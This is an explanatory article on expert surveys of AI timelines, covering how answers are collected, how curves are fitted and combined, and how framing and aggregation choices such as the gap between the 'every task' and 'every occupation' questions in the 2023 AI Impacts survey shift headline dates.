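# Expert surveys on AI timelines: how they are made, combined and used in policy

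## What an AI timeline survey asks and how the answers become a headline

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a stated level of ability. The level is usually high, such as the ability to do most human jobs, the ability to do every task that people do, or "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), a term for broadly human-like ability that authors define slightly differently. No tested theory yields such a date, so since 1972 researchers have asked people for their judgment, most often people who work on AI. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports on one such survey, counts 19 surveys by that year. Researchers use surveys because some aspects of AI progress are hard to measure, and pooling the beliefs of many informed people may give realistic odds where measurement fails.

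The answers reach newspapers, legislatures and government reports, often as a single year, which poorly summarizes what most respondents believe.

### One respondent, three points

Suppose a survey team asks a machine-learning researcher when machines will be able to do every human job. She gives a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090.

Her answers can be plotted as three points on a chart with years along the bottom and probability up the side: 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090. A line through the points is a cumulative distribution, which gives the probability that the event has happened by each year. The line can never fall, because anything that has happened by 2045 has also happened by 2046. If straight segments join the points, the line rises by about 2.7 percentage points a year between 2030 and 2045, then by about 0.9 points a year until 2090. The remaining 10% covers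 the years after 2090 and the possibility that the event never happens.

The line crosses 50% in 2045, so that year is the median of her distribution. She thinks the machines are as likely as not to exist by then, but she gives less than a 3% chance that they will first arrive in 2045 itself.

If a newspaper reports only "2045", it leaves out her one-in-ten chance of the event by 2030 and the half of her probability spread over the decades after 2045. A second researcher who answered 2043, 2045 and 2047 would be reported in the same way. Yet the first researcher gives the event about a 23% chance by 2035 and the second gives it almost none, so a government that believed the first would have reason to start preparing much sooner. For this reason, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) advises against reducing survey results to the 50% year and suggests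 giving two points on the curve instead. For the invented respondent, the event would be described as unlikely (20%) by 2034 and probable (80%) by 2079.

### The stages from questionnaire to policy brief

Researchers choose whom to ask, word the question, fit a curve to each person's answers, combine the curves, and choose a headline number. Others then cite that number, and it can end up in a policy brief. Each of these six steps can change the number.

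Survey answers depend heavily on who is asked. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 39% of US adults expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 91% of staff at Anthropic, the AI company that published the research. Wording can also shift a date by decades, even within one profession. In the 2023 survey by the research project AI Impacts, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), the forecast was a 50% chance by 2047 when the question was about machines outperforming people at every task, and by 2116 when it was about every occupation.

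Analysts fit a curve to each respondent's answers to estimate probabilities for the years the survey didn't ask about, and those estimates depend partly on the shape they choose. Straight segments give the invented respondent a 63% chance by 2060, while a curve that rises quickly after 2045 and then flattens gives her closer to 70%. This seems to be the least troublesome stage. Adamczewski tried several families of curve on the 2023 answers, and the combined result hardly changed.

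Combining people's curves produces an aggregate forecast, a single distribution or number that depends on the rule used to combine them. Suppose three people put their 50% years at 2035, 2045 and 2300. The median, or middle answer, is 2045. The average is 2127 because the one very late answer makes it much later.

Most reports use the 50% year as their headline figure, but they can choose a different probability. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, compares groups of experts by the year in which each group's estimate reaches 25%. For respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey, that year is about 2032, whereas their 50% year is 2047.

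Works that cite a survey can leave out still more of its results. Adamczewski looked at 20 academic works that cite the 2023 survey. Of the seven that gave at least one of its two main dates, six gave only the earlier one, which is for tasks, and one gave both. The press did much the same. VentureBeat, a technology news site, ran its story under a headline about a 50% chance that AI beats humans at all tasks in 20 years.

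### From Michie's poll to standing panels

In the earliest known survey, in 1972, the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how many years would pass before computers showed intelligence at an adult human level. A quarter said more than fifty years, 19% said fifty and 17% said twenty. Small polls followed much later, mostly at conferences, and their results depended heavily on the conference. In 2006 organisers asked the audience a related question at a Dartmouth College meeting for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research. Of the 123 people who answered, 41% thought that machines would need more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% chose "never". Three years later, 21 attendees of a conference devoted to AGI gave machines a 50% chance of doing Nobel-level research by 2045. Both the questions and the groups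 differed between polls, and AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys*, a table of these polls, warns that several of the groups probably over-represent people optimistic about early success.

Müller and Bostrom, two philosophers at Oxford, ran the first survey to become a standard reference, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). In 2012 and 2013 they sent a short online questionnaire to four groups. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) as a machine able to do the work of most human professions "at least as well as a typical human". They asked respondents by what year HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of existing, assuming that science continues without major disruption. Respondents could choose any year up to 5000 or tick "never". The table gives each group's median answers.

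| Group | Replies | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

In their summary, Müller and Bostrom reported a one in two chance "around 2040-2050" and a nine in ten chance by 2075. Those figures depended on which groups were surveyed and how their answers were combined. Attendees of the AGI conferences, which attracted people committed to building general AI, had the highest response rate and supplied 42% of the answers. Their median year for a 50% chance was 2040, the same as the pooled median, while the other three groups' medians were 2048 or 2050. Using the median rather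 than the mean made a larger difference. The mean of the 50% years is 2081, four decades later than the median, because answers could be far in the future but not in the past. Müller and Bostrom also left the "never" answers out of these calculations. At the 90% level, 28 people, about one in six, answered "never", and counting them as very late answers could only have moved the median later.

Non-response bias can also skew a survey. It arises when the people who answer differ in opinion from those who do not. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, declined to answer, saying "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 non-respondents for an answer and got three replies, which gave no sign that non-respondents expect HLMI later. They acknowledged that three replies were too few to settle the question.

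Respondents also gave, on average, a 31% probability that HLMI would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity in the long run. This figure is a mean, unlike the dates, and the groups behind it differed. The two conference groups put the probability of an "existential catastrophe" at 18% and 24%, the most-cited authors at 8% and the Greek association at 6%.

Müller and Bostrom stressed that they wanted to "gauge the perception" of experts, not to obtain well-founded predictions. Writers who cited the figures soon dropped such qualifications. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) states that the median expert "placed the advent of human-level AI around 2040-2050". This omits the one in two chance and adds the phrase "human-level", which Müller and Bostrom had kept off their questionnaire because it provokes resistance. Müller and Bostrom are partly to blame, because they asked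 "by what year" but wrote "around" in their own summary.

AI Impacts has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its team invites every author it can reach from leading AI publication venues, rather than relying on conference audiences. In 2023 it sent about 20,000 invitations and received 2,778 replies. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* of October 2025, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, described the 2024 results as "coming soon". The survey kept Müller and Bostrom's term HLMI but changed the definition from a machine that can do most professions as well as a typical human to one that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a report from the policy research organisation RAND, cites the 69-year gap between the two AI Impacts questions but explains HLMI in Müller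 and Bostrom's older words. Anyone who relies on that passage will think the date 2047 refers to a much less capable machine than the one the respondents had in mind.

Expert opinion on AI can change within a few months, so a survey run every year or two can miss changes. The newest kind of survey is a standing panel whose members answer new questions in regular rounds. The largest of these, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, has monthly rounds. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's AGI forecast as a median year, with the 25% and 75% years on either side. Unlike the older surveys, the panel includes people with a track record in forecasting as well as people who know AI.

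### Experts in AI and experts in forecasting

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that eminent analysts of the cold war disagreed about almost everything that mattered. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recounts how this raised the question of what "expert" meant. One answer is to ignore credentials and track how accurate people's forecasts are. A forecaster is well calibrated if her stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that about 70% of the things she calls 70% likely come true. Researchers call people superforecasters if they have a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-range questions, typically about politics and economics.

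Measuring calibration requires many resolved questions, and pooled forecasts do well on such questions. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. The forecasts, made hours to years ahead, generally matched the rates at which events occurred, though with systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. Forecasts for 2045 have no such record. Even in 2045, there will be only one outcome per forecaster, which is too little to tell good calibration from luck.

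AI researchers know the technology, but publishing papers on one kind of algorithm does not train them to judge where a whole field is heading or to put numbers on their beliefs. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in AI forecasting. Superforecasters are skilled at forecasting, but 80,000 Hours notes that they know less about AI and that skill at predicting next year's elections may not carry over to unprecedented events decades away. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives some support to that doubt. It compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that superforecasters were among those who underestimated progress most, while AI experts also underestimated it, but by less.

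Grace grants that the survey answers are rough estimates, but argues that guessing is unavoidable because a government that speeds up or regulates a technology is already acting on some view of the future. She adds that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unspoken guess of whoever happens to decide. This is a reason to use surveys rather than nothing, but it doesn't settle whose guesses to prefer.

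By late 2026, the candidate forecasters include AI programs. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that in a contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus, ten professional forecasters finished ahead of a team of the ten best AI programs, but by a margin far too small to be statistically significant. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, judges that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, and says the next task is to find out how quickly that success fades on other kinds of questions.

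## The AI Impacts survey of 2023: two similar questions, answers 69 years apart

The 2023 AI Impacts survey asked one random group of AI researchers when AI would be able to do every task, and another when it would be able to do every occupation. The groups' combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. Because the groups were random, the 69-year difference must come almost entirely from the questions.

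### How the survey worked

Grace and colleagues invited researchers who had published in 2022 at any of six venues. Five are conferences, where AI researchers publish most of their work (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI), and the sixth is a journal, JMLR. The survey ran from 5 to 24 October 2023. About 18,500 of the email addresses worked, and 2,778 people replied, a response rate of 15%. The team offered $50 for completing the questionnaire, which took about 15 minutes. A preprint followed in January 2024, and the peer-reviewed version appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025.

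At each stage of the questionnaire, respondents received one of several questions at random, so each question has well under 2,778 answers. The lower counts don't mean that people skipped questions.

For every milestone, each forecast consisted of three pairs of a year and a probability. A separate random draw decided whether a respondent would supply the years or the probabilities throughout the survey. Half the respondents got fixed-probabilities questions, which asked in how many years the milestone would have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. The other half got fixed-years questions, which asked how likely the milestone was within 10, 20 and 50 years. For high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the longest period was 40 years because an earlier survey had used that number by mistake, and the team kept it so that the rounds would stay comparable.

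The team first removed answers that could not be right, such as probabilities that fell as the years went on. If someone had typed "2033" where the question called for a number of years, the team changed it to 10. Respondents could write "never", which the team entered as 100 million years. Müller and Bostrom had left such answers out. The team then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves.

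According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all the questions match those of the first round in 2016 and the 2022 round. For new questions, the team first interviewed AI researchers and students to find out how they understood the wording.

### Every task and every occupation

The survey asked one group of respondents about HLMI, which it defined as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It asked the other group about full automation of labor (FAOL), which arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that unaided machines could do each one better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions excluded work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. Both also included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so a machine that could do a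 job would count even if no employer ever bought it.

The table shows the combined forecasts from the three rounds for which Grace and colleagues report dates.

| Round | Answers (HLMI / FAOL) | HLMI, 10% | HLMI, 50% | FAOL, 10% | FAOL, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 259 / 97 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 461 / 202 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 1,714 / 774 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

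(The journal article has 2136 in its text for the 2016 FAOL date and 2138 in its appendix.)

These dates are in the wrong order. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation. If anything, FAOL is the easier milestone, because its definition requires only that suitable machines "could be built". People with consistent beliefs would therefore give FAOL at least as high a probability as HLMI in any given year. In all three rounds, the researchers gave FAOL a lower probability, and its 50% date came 75, 104 and 69 years after the one for HLMI.

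The gap is smaller for the 10% dates, which were ten years apart in 2023, although for someone planning that year this was still the difference between having four years to prepare and having fourteen. The gap may widen at 50% partly because an average of many curves is sensitive to people who expect the milestone centuries from now or never. If 30% of a group think it will never arrive, the other 70% must give it an average probability of 71% before the group's average reaches 50%. A moderate increase in such answers can delay the 50% date by decades while barely changing the 10% date.

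Individual forecasts for both milestones ranged very widely, so neither date represents a consensus. The confidence band around the 2023 curve is narrow because the large sample makes the average precise, not because researchers had come to agree. Researchers seem to be aware of their disagreement. When the team asked 671 respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, 46% answered "a moderate amount" and 10% "a lot". Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others did, while citation counts and years in the field had no significant effect.

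### Possible causes of the gap

Grace and colleagues write, "We do not know what accounts for this gap." They reason that if the two definitions describe the same event, the gap must be a framing effect, meaning that the wording changed people's answers. They also point to two differences in how respondents were asked the questions.

Only the HLMI group had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The FAOL group could allow for a world war or a ban on AI research, either of which might delay automation. This would make the FAOL forecast later, but a rough calculation suggests that it cannot explain much of the gap. By 80,000 Hours' reading of the survey, the HLMI forecast reaches 25% in about 2032, when the FAOL forecast is still below 10%. If disruption alone explained this difference, the FAOL group must have thought science had less than a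 40% chance of avoiding major disruption over the next nine years. It seems unlikely that AI researchers were that pessimistic in the autumn of 2023.

The FAOL question also came at the end of a series. Respondents first forecast when machines could fully take over four occupations: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated, and forecast when that would be possible. Someone who had just answered 2120 for mathematicians could hardly say that all occupations would be automatable by 2050. The HLMI group had no such reminder of the hardest cases. Respondents most often named occupations in computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences, so many seem to have had work like their own in mind.

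Other answers in the survey fit this explanation. The combined 50% dates for surgeon and for AI researcher are both later than the date for HLMI, although HLMI would include everything that surgeons and AI researchers do. The same is true of at least one task: in their preprint, Grace and colleagues report a 50% point 27 years away for solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, compared with 24 years for machines that can do every task. People apparently give later dates when asked about a specific hard job than when asked about "every task". But the difference for the mathematics problem is only three years, so thinking of one hard example does not by itself add decades.

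The preprint includes two more suggestions, based on the team's experience of testing the questions, that are not in the journal version. One is that respondents may think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". The survey's other results are evidence against this being a main cause of the gap. Respondents gave an even chance that a machine could wire a new house within 17 years, or by about 2040, and they expected machines to fold laundry even sooner. Of the four named occupations, AI researcher had the latest date, although it involves the least manual work.

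Respondents may also have taken FAOL to mean that employers have replaced their workers, despite the instruction to think of feasibility. "Full automation of labor" sounds like it describes an economy rather than a laboratory result. The published answers don't show how respondents read the phrase.

Another part of the survey casts doubt on a 69-year lag between the automation of tasks and of occupations. Some researchers may sincerely expect a long lag, perhaps because a job involves judgment and coordination that no list of tasks captures. But the team also asked respondents to suppose that HLMI exists and estimate the chance that AI would then become vastly better than humans at all professions. The median answer was 10% within two years and 60% within thirty. Researchers who expected occupations to trail tasks by about seventy years would have given a much lower figure for thirty years.

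The HLMI date may be too early, although all of these explanations treat the FAOL date as the odd one. In *AI Impacts Survey*, on the blog thezvi, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz calls "every task" a very high bar because it includes physical as well as intellectual tasks and requires machines to do them both better and more cheaply. Respondents who read quickly may have pictured a less capable system, such as one that does most office work well. If so, 2047 is their date for a weaker machine than the definition describes.

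Grace and colleagues also have evidence that favours the earlier date. They asked respondents how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance it had covered in that time. Extrapolating each answer linearly gave a median of 19 years until the respondent's area reached human level, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. The method tends to give late dates, because it ignores the acceleration that most respondents reported. But reaching human level in one area, such as speech recognition, is far short of building a machine that can do everything, and Grace and colleagues describe the estimate as very rough.

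A future round could separate some of these causes by giving some respondents the FAOL question without the series of occupations, and others the same question with the assumption of undisrupted science. In 2023 everyone in the FAOL group saw the occupations and no one in it saw the assumption, so the two effects cannot be told apart. The team concludes more generally that if small changes in a question lead to large changes in the answers, then even the average of many answers to one version is a poor guide to what will happen.

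### Asking for a year or for a probability

The choice between fixed-years and fixed-probabilities questions produced a second framing effect, this time with the same definition for everyone. Among the 875 people who were given probabilities for HLMI and asked for years, the combined forecast reached 50% after 17 years, in 2040. Among the 837 who were given years and asked for probabilities, it reached 50% after 34 years, in 2057.

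For a person with consistent beliefs, the type of question would make no difference. The hypothetical researcher in the previous section gave HLMI-like machines a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090. If the team had instead asked her in 2023 for the probability within 10, 20 and 40 years, she would have read about 18% by 2033, 45% by 2043 and 66% by 2063 off the same line. But in 2016, 2022 and 2023, real respondents who got the fixed-years version gave lower probabilities than the other group's answers implied, so the difference is not an accident of one sample.

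It is unclear why this happens. Asking when something will be 90% likely may suggest that it will be at some point, and a respondent has to write "never" to reject the idea. Asking about the next ten years doesn't suggest this, and a low percentage is an easy answer for anyone who is unsure. Grace and colleagues say in the preprint that they don't know whether either version is more accurate, so they weight the two equally.

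The headline date of 2047 therefore combines the answers of two groups, whose dates differed by 17 years because they had to fill in the form differently. If the survey had used only one version of the form, the headline date would have been 2040 or 2057. All three dates come from curves fitted to people's answers and then averaged. The journal article does not give the plain median of the years and percentages people entered, but the team has put the anonymised answers online.

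The effect also complicates comparisons with other surveys. Müller and Bostrom asked only for years, the version of the question that produces earlier dates. Comparing their pooled median of 2040 with AI Impacts' 2047 therefore doesn't establish that experts became more cautious over the decade, because the surveys used different types of question as well as different definitions. The 2023 respondents who were asked for years also arrived at 2040, under a more demanding definition.

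### Thirteen years earlier within fourteen months

Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, the 50% date for HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047. This 13-year shift is informative even though either framing effect is larger, because both rounds used the same questions and the same even split between the two versions, so framing should affect both results in much the same way. A survey can therefore be a fairly good guide to whether researchers have changed their minds about HLMI, even if it is a bad guide to when HLMI will arrive.

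This reasoning holds only if nothing else changed between the rounds, but the range of venues did. In 2022 the team invited authors from only two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and in 2023 it added the other four venues. Grace and colleagues compared the 2023 respondents who had published at the original two with those who had not. Their 50% dates for HLMI differed by about three months, so the new venues cannot account for the thirteen-year shift. For FAOL the difference was about six years, still small compared with the 48-year shift.

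The team also tested whether the shift could be due to chance, using only people who had given years. They compared trimmed means, which are averages taken after dropping the most extreme answers, and found that the average wait for a 50% chance of HLMI had shortened by about 12 years, with a confidence interval from 8 to 17. They report no such test for the people who had given probabilities. They do note that this group's forecast of 34 years was shorter than the combined forecast of 37 years in 2022, but that is weaker evidence because it compares one version of the question with a mixture of both, and more than a year had passed between the surveys.

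So researchers probably did come to expect HLMI about a decade sooner. The most likely cause is that, between the rounds, OpenAI released ChatGPT and then GPT-4, and AI became a subject of public debate. In the previous six years, the date had moved by only one year, from 2061 to 2060, so expert opinion seems to change in jumps rather than at a steady rate. It would be a mistake to expect the date to move another thirteen years earlier with every round.

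The forecasts for particular tasks moved much less than the forecast for HLMI. Of the 32 tasks that appeared in both rounds, 21 had an earlier date in 2023 and 11 a later one, and on average the dates came forward by one year. Forecasts for nearer events have less room to move, but the task forecasts also moved less in proportion. The wait for HLMI shrank by more than a third, from 37 years to 24, whereas one year is about a tenth of the wait for a typical task. The events of 2023 seem to have changed researchers' general view of where AI was heading more than their estimates for tasks such as doing laundry, playing poker or writing pop songs.

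The changes since 2016 are more mixed. Of 18 tasks that the team compared, 15 had later dates in 2023 than in 2016. The 10% date for HLMI was also two years later, while the 50% date was 14 years earlier. Depending on the number chosen, a writer could use the same survey to report that researchers had grown more confident about AI since 2016 or slightly less confident.

The FAOL dates have been the least stable. The 50% date moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022 and then 48 years earlier by 2023. Only 97 people answered the question in the first round and 202 in the second, and forecasts that run into the next century can swing widely when a few dozen people change. The team's test gives good evidence that the FAOL date moved earlier between 2022 and 2023 but very little evidence of how far, since the confidence interval runs from 13 to 62 years.

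### The 2024 round

The results of the 2024 survey, which Grace had promised "soon" in October 2025, were out by late November 2026. The project's website listed them as AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". All the respondents had published at top AI venues. The website calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which cannot be right, since the same page lists 2,778 respondents for 2023.

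The subtitle suggests that the forecasts moved earlier again. But the website summary has no dates for HLMI or FAOL, so it does not show how far they moved or whether the answers to the two questions are still decades apart.

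## One set of answers, several headline dates: the reanalysis of the 2023 survey

The dates 2047 and 2116 depend partly on choices that analysts made after collecting the answers. In 2024 Adamczewski reanalyzed the raw answers, made some of those choices differently, and got a 50% chance of full automation by 2073. The table compares that result with the two forecasts that Grace and colleagues published.

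| Question | Rule for combining | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (every task) | Mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL (every occupation) | Mean of probabilities | 2051 | 2116 | 2843 |
| Both questions pooled | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Adamczewski changed the analysis in four ways: he fitted a more flexible curve to each person's answers, combined the curves by taking the median instead of the mean, merged the two questions, and showed how far opinions ranged. He was very confident that showing the range was an improvement and moderately confident about merging the questions. He had "very low" confidence that the median is better than the mean, although he rated the effect of that switch on the numbers as high.

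AI Impacts posted the reanalysis on its website and recommended it to readers in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. AI Impacts also plans to use the new code for later rounds of the survey. The old analysis used a set of notebooks that someone had to run by hand in an undocumented order, so outsiders had no practical way to repeat it.

### Fitting a curve to three answers

Respondents typed in numbers and never saw a curve. An analyst studying one version of one question may do best to use those numbers as they are. But half the respondents gave years and the other half gave probabilities, and an analyst can't combine the two kinds of answer without first turning each person's three points into a full curve. Comparing HLMI with FAOL raises the same difficulty, because the longest period was 40 years for one and 50 for the other. So does comparing survey rounds, because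 "within ten years" ends in a different year each time.

Grace and colleagues used the gamma distribution, a standard family of curves for waiting times. It has two adjustable numbers, shape and scale, so an analyst can make the curve pass through two points, but it will generally miss a third.

The invented researcher gives a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090. If she answers in 2023, a gamma curve with a shape of 2 and a scale of about 13 years passes through her first two answers. But it reaches 90% in 2074, 16 years before her date, and 96% by 2090. Any gamma curve that comes closer to her third answer misses at least one of the other two.

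The fitting program picks the curve with the smallest total error, so the result depends on how it measures error. The original analysis minimised the sum of (pᵢ − qᵢ)², where pᵢ is the probability in the respondent's answer and qᵢ is the curve's probability at the same point. This gives a miss of five percentage points the same weight everywhere, even though moving from 50% to 55% is a small change of mind and moving from 99% to 94% makes it six times as likely that the event has not happened.

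As a result, some individual curves fit very poorly. Adamczewski found that when the gamma curve could not fit all three answers, it tended to match two and miss the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% answer. One respondent thought the milestone 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%, reducing the chance of a later date from one in ten to one in several thousand. He informally estimated that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor.

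He tried two fixes. The first was to measure error by log loss, the sum of −[pᵢ log qᵢ + (1 − pᵢ) log(1 − qᵢ)], which grows very large when a curve turns modest doubt into near certainty. The second was to use his own family of curves, which pass exactly through all three points. (The method is proprietary, but he released the fitted curves.) Neither fix changed the combined forecast much, nor did two other standard families of curves. He admits that he does not fully understand why, since some of the gamma's errors are consistently in the same direction. The most likely reason is that most of the individual fits were acceptable.

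### Three ways to combine probabilities

Suppose n experts give probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ that a milestone will arrive by a certain year.

The mean of probabilities, or linear pool, is (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)/n. Grace and colleagues calculate it for each year to get their combined curve. The median is the middle value of the ordered probabilities. For the geometric mean of odds, the analyst converts each probability to odds, oᵢ = pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ), then multiplies the odds together and takes the nth root, O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n). The combined probability is O/(1 + O).

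If five experts answer 2%, 5%, 10%, 60% and 95%, their mean is 34% and their median is 10%. Their odds are about 0.020, 0.053, 0.111, 1.5 and 19, which multiply to 0.0034. The fifth root of that product is 0.32, the geometric mean of the odds, which converts to a probability of 0.32/1.32, or 24%. The table shows what happens when one of the five changes an answer.

| Answers (%) | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
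|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 10, 60, 95 | 34% | 10% | 24% |
| 0.02, 5, 10, 60, 95 | 34% | 10% | 11% |
| 0, 5, 10, 60, 95 | 34% | 10% | 0% |
| 2, 5, 55, 60, 95 | 43% | 55% | 34% |

An expert who says 0.02% instead of 2% claims to know far more, and only the geometric mean of odds gives that claim much weight. Adamczewski finds this attractive in theory, but advises using the method only where extreme answers should be taken at face value, because they may come from overconfident people.

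The last row shows a weakness of the median. One person in the middle changed her mind, and the median went from 10% to 55%. This can happen whenever a group is split into two camps with few people in between. The FAOL answers for 2080 and 2100 look like that, with one large cluster of respondents near zero and another near certainty.

The geometric mean of odds can't be used for this survey, for the reason in the third row. An answer of 0% has odds of zero, which makes the whole product zero regardless of the other answers. An answer of 100% has infinite odds, which makes the result 100%. If a group contains both, the result is undefined. At least half of the respondents who gave a probability for FAOL within ten years answered 0%. Many fitted curves also come so close to 0 or 1 that a computer rounds them to those values.

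An analyst can avoid the problem by capping the answers, for instance by treating those below 10% as 10% and those above 90% as 90%. This raises the five experts' combined estimate from 24% to 31%. But the analyst has to choose the caps, and that choice greatly changes the result in the survey data, so Adamczewski rejects the method for headline figures. He did use it for comparison, and found that the ordinary mean of the HLMI and FAOL answers roughly equals the geometric mean of odds with caps at 10% and 90%. Taking the mean therefore in effect ignores how far answers fall beyond those limits, which is odd because the survey asked half its respondents about 10% and 90% chances.

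The rule can work on smaller sets of forecasts. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Atkinson applied it to gamma curves for another group's AGI forecasts and got results close to that group's own combined figures.

Averaging the years at which people reach a given probability, instead of the probabilities they give for a fixed year, works badly because a few very late answers can dominate the mean. Such answers put Müller and Bostrom's mean four decades after their median, and the gap is far larger in the 2023 survey. Among respondents who supplied years for FAOL, the median wait for a 50% chance was 70 years and the mean was about 784,000. With "never" entered as 100 million years, three or four such answers among roughly 390 people would produce that mean. For HLMI, the median was 20 years and the mean 1,310.

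Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, describe a more general problem, which is that averages depend on the scale. If one expert expects to wait 10 years and another 1,000, the ordinary average is 505 years, but averaging on a logarithmic scale gives 100. The question itself doesn't determine which scale is right. The mean of probabilities and the geometric mean of odds differ in the same way, because the second is an average on the log-odds scale. A median depends only on the order of the answers, so it is the same on any of these scales.

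The same property makes the median convenient for timelines. A curve that never falls has reached 50% by 2060 if and only if its 50% year is 2060 or earlier. The same curves therefore make up the majority whether we count probabilities or years, so the median of the probabilities gives the same curve as the median of the years. Adamczewski says he chose the median only for this convenience.

When quantities depend on one another, their medians can be inconsistent even if every expert's answers are consistent. In an example from Dietrich and List, three economists each estimate productivity per worker, the number of workers, and GDP, which is the product of the two. Each economist's figures are consistent, but the median productivity times the median workforce is €2,756 billion, while the median GDP is €2,900 billion. Averages have a similar problem. Likewise, adding the survey's median date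 for HLMI to its median answer about how soon vastly superhuman AI would follow need not give the median date respondents would have given for the later event, so the sum should be treated with caution as a forecast from the experts.

### What moved the date from 2047 to 2073

Pooling the questions and using the median each contribute separately to the difference between the new headline date and the old one. Adamczewski notes in a footnote that his method and the original give very similar 50% years when applied to each question on its own, so the later date must come mainly from adding the FAOL answers.

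A rough calculation supports this. If both questions have equal weight, the mean of the pooled answers is halfway between the two published mean curves. Drawing straight lines between the published points puts that halfway curve at 50% in about 2081. The true date is probably a few years earlier, close to 2073, because the real curves level off as they rise. Pooling the questions would have moved the date by 25 years or more even if Adamczewski had kept the mean.

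Using the median mainly affects the two ends of the forecast, making it look more certain there. By the same rough calculation, the pooled mean reaches 20% in about 2037, eleven years before the pooled median. The median passes 80% in 2103, while the mean is still only at about 65% in 2116.

Adamczewski saw this pattern for HLMI, FAOL and all four named occupations. For early years, most respondents give a low probability and a minority give a high one, which raises the mean but not the median. For much later years, most respondents are nearly certain, but a minority still give a probability near zero, which lowers the mean and produces the strange date of 2843. If more than a fifth of respondents gave FAOL no chance of ever happening, the mean would never reach 80%.

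The raw FAOL answers show how large the early difference can be. Among respondents who gave years, the median answer put a 10% chance of FAOL 40 years away. Among those who gave probabilities, the median answer was a 10% chance within 50 years. A median curve must therefore reach 10% between 2063 and 2073, whereas the published mean curve reaches it in 2037.

For a government, these early years matter more than the 50% date. An official preparing for a one-in-five chance of automation would have until about 2037 under the pooled mean and 2048 under the pooled median. The median leaves out the minority who expect automation soon because they are outnumbered. That is a poor reason to exclude their view if the official cannot tell which group is right, and the mean includes it. This favours the mean for planning against early arrival, even though the date it gives at the far end is unhelpful.

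Adamczewski also suggests wording for reporting his result. The shortest version is that experts think full automation "is most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103". This fairly describes where 60% of the probability lies, but it leaves out the 20% before 2048. His two-point version, that full automation is unlikely (20%) by 2048 and probable (80%) by 2103, includes that 20% and is only a few words longer.

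### A precise average of scattered opinions

Grace and colleagues calculated the narrow confidence band around their average curve by bootstrapping. A computer draws many new samples from the actual respondents, allowing repeats, and recalculates the average for each. The band covers the middle 95% of those averages. It shows how much the average might have differed if the survey had happened to sample other researchers from the same population.

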